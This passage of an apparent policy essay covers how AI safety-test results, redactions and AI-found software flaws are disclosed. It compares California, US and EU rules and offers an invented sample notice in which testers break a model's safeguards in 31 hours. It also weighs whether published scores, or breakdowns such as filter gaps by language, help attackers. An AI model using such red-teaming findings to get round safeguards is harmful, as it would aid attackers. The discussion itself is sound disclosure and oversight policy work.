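- They allow more time for systems that nobody can repair in a month, such as industrial controls, and record the reason.
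- They shorten the limit to about a week if criminals are already using the flaw, as Anthropic does.
- They publish the number of overdue flaws, without details.

The last rule would show whether anyone keeps to the deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings on Anthropic's ledger that had passed the 90-day limit without disclosure, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic gave the maintainers responsible for overdue high- and critical-severity flaws another 30 days. Publishing hundreds of unrepaired flaws at once would have been worse, but repeated extensions remove the pressure to meet the deadline.

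A regime also has to settle who reports a flaw found during a review. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers those Anthropic finds. A government tester needs its own policy. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's more recent five-stage plan lets the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This is a good default, since maintainers usually know who depends on their code. If the tester is an intelligence agency that might want to keep a flaw for its own operations, an official outside the agency should have to give written approval for any delay in reporting it.

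Testers should report a flaw on the day they confirm it rather than at the end of the review. If they confirm one on day 10 and the details can be withheld for 30 days, the details come out on day 40. A public summary on day 31 can mention that the flaw exists but not where it is.

### Three sets of publication rules

California's SB 53 is in force, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law. The table draws on the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the U.S. House of Representatives bill and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

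| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the public gets** | A report by the time of release. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results. | A report by the time of release, covering risk assessments and their results. The largest developers also publish their outside evaluator's reports. | A summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks |
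| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Protecting safeguards, security and sensitive commercial information |
| **Reasons for redactions** | Required, as far as the secret allows | Required | Not required |
| **Full copy for the regulator** | Not required, but the developer must keep the hidden text for five years | Required | Required, unless national security law forbids it |

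The European regulator gets by far the most detail. A developer's full report must include all relevant test results, an explanation of how it scored the tests and brought out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The regulator can use the samples to check whether the scoring was fair. The developer must also explain its choice of outside evaluator, or why it had none.

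European citizens get much less information. The Open Data Institute criticises the Code because signatories don't have to share their model documentation with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on how much they disclose, also finds that the EU's AI Act requires them to tell the public little. The index's lead helped write the Code, so the finding is unlikely to reflect hostility to the EU's approach.

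As written, the FRONTIER Act seems best for informing the public about a new model, but it would let a developer postpone its report if it first released the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons and sent the report to the Under Secretary. Under that rule, the public might have learned nothing official about Mythos Preview, which went only to partners. UK AISI published its results on that model despite the limited release, with no obvious harm.

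None of the three requires publishing how many days testers had, how uncertain the results are or who paid for the tests. Adding these details would take developers almost no effort.

### Who checks a redaction

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact, and nobody routinely checks those decisions. Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify" in their Carnegie Endowment report, but redactions rely mostly on trust. An investigator could ask for the redacted text within five years, but would need some reason to be suspicious.

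OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness. In her commentary on it, Khan objects that the grounds for redaction are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The yearly audit doesn't solve this, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether its public report is complete. Khan proposes a fixed list of contents, someone to settle disputes, and a confidential, unredacted copy for a regulator.

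The unredacted copy matters most because a developer that knows the regulator can read the hidden passage has less reason to pass off an embarrassing score as a trade secret. The regulator need only check a random sample. If it examines a fifth of all redactions and ten are improper, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The copies would also attract thieves, because one office would hold several developers' secrets. Developers should therefore leave out anything the regulator can judge the report without, such as working attack code, and describe it instead.

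The FRONTIER Act includes the filing but only part of the rest. Its 30-day procedure for disputed redactions applies to the outside evaluators' periodic reports, not to the report released with a new model. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could start the procedure, and the evaluators' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A researcher who suspected that a developer was hiding a bad result would have to persuade one of these officials to act. Congress could extend the procedure to cover the reports released with new models and let anyone submit a complaint, while allowing the regulator to reject weak complaints quickly.

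*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators state whether a redaction is material to their conclusions, which can help readers even if the evaluators don't pursue every dispute to the end. Readers who learn that a redaction is material can give the report less weight or press for more information. The paper also warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer leave the arrangement, may attract more participants but could keep bad findings from being published.

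For reports by government testers, the full copy should go to someone outside the testing agency, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance. Filing a copy with a regulator doesn't work when the government makes the redactions, as it did in the documents about the US framework.

### A sample public notice

The notice below is for an invented model with serious cyber ability, after a 30-day review by a government institute.

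> **Larch 4: results of safety testing**
>
> We tested the final version of Alder AI's model Larch 4 over 22 working days, from 1 to 30 March 2027. Alder let us switch off its safeguards and train it further. We examined the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without safeguards, Larch 4 can take over a small company's network with little human help. It solved 72% of our hacking tasks (likely range 62% to 80%), above the 60% line we treat as dangerous. It stayed below our line for biology. Our experts broke its safeguards in 31 hours. Alder strengthened them, and they then held for another 93 hours of testing. We did not test fraud or attacks on well-defended networks. Larch 4 found 12 unknown flaws in common software. We have told the makers, and we ask readers to install updates promptly. Taxpayers paid for this work. We have withheld our test questions so that we can reuse them.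 We have also withheld details of the flaws and our attacks because criminals could use them.

Each sentence gives the public something useful without giving an attacker much help:

| Subject of the sentence | What a citizen learns | What an attacker still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Version and dates** | The result applies to the product on sale, and testers had a full month | How to get at the weights |
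| **Access** | Testers measured the model's full ability, not just what the public version allows | How to remove the safeguards |
| **Risks examined** | Which dangers the notice covers | Which targets and organisms the tests involved |
| **Small company's network** | What a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do | The steps of the attack |
| **Hacking score** | The result is above the line even after allowing for chance | Which tasks the model solved |
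| **Biology** | Testers found less danger here | How close it came, and where it failed |
| **Broken safeguards** | The original protection was inadequate | Which method worked |
| **Strengthened safeguards** | The new protection lasted three times as long without breaking | What the new filter looks for |
| **Untested dangers** | The notice is no assurance about fraud or large companies' networks | Whether the model would succeed there |
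| **Unknown flaws** | Updates in the coming weeks may be urgent | Which products have the flaws |
| **Makers and updates** | Repairs are under way, and users have something to do | When each repair will arrive |
| **Payment** | The developer did not pay its own examiner | Nothing of use is missing |
| **Withheld details** | What is missing, and why | The details themselves |

The sentence about the 31 hours is the most debatable. An attacker learns from it that skilled people once got through in less than a week of work, and may be encouraged to try. But the sentence describes safeguards that no longer exist, and without it readers could not tell a model that needed repairs from one that passed at the first attempt. If Alder had not yet strengthened the safeguards, the testers should have left out the time until it did, or said only that the safeguards were inadequate.

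The number of flaws is safe to publish because many companies make common software. If all 12 were in one well-known product, the notice should not name it or describe it closely enough for readers to guess which it is.

### How recent reports compare with the list

Recent reports are strongest in how they present results. UK AISI's April report on Mythos Preview included the number of attempts, the token limit and the main weakness of the simulated network. METR published both of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed OpenAI's right to approve the post, which readers need to know to judge METR's independence. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stated that some of the biology testing used an earlier version.

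They are weaker on testing time and the testers' independence. Few give the number of days testers had, and the public learned of CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's later safeguards from Anthropic. That opinion may well be accurate, but a government tester should publish its own conclusion.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, reviewed earlier research and concluded that reports frequently failed to convey the tests' limits and uncertainty. It also criticised publishing results only for models with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Anthropic avoided that mistake in the hacking tests reported in its 2026 card.

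The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to developers' safety frameworks are less relevant here, because their study graded policies, not test reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers disclosure more broadly. It came out too soon after the EU's Code to measure the Code's effect on how much companies disclosed, though it found signs that the Code had changed what they disclosed. All three studies predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, so they can't show whether the newest reports are typical or unusually good. A regulator could find out cheaply by grading every public report against the same list each year.

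### Does even a score help attackers?

Some people would object that the sample notice still gives too much away. Suppose a gang has the means to steal one of five unreleased models, and only one of them is good at hacking. The gang would have a 20% chance of guessing the right one, but with published scores it would know which one to steal. A hostile state could use the same information to decide which company to spy on.

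This argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the developer has used. Once a model is on sale, a criminal can try it and compare it with others, so an official score adds little to what they can learn. Developers also advertise their models' abilities, often in more detail than a public notice would give, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Defenders have more to gain from a published score because most of them will never run their own tests. A bank that maintains thousands of programs may repair them sooner if it learns that a public model can now break into networks like its own. People deciding whether to buy the model, insure its users or regulate its developer also need this information.

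A breakdown of the score can help attackers. If a report showed that a model's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 60% in another language, attackers would know which language to use. Likewise, a high score for attacking one brand of industrial controller would suggest a target. Testers should publish one overall result for each danger and put the breakdown in the restricted report.

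Secrecy about scores could also protect the developer or the government from embarrassment, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that was the reason. Testers should therefore publish scores by default and allow exceptions only for a stated reason and a limited time. For an unreleased model at serious risk of theft, they could report only that it is above the danger threshold, then publish the score when the model is released or a better one makes it less attractive to steal.
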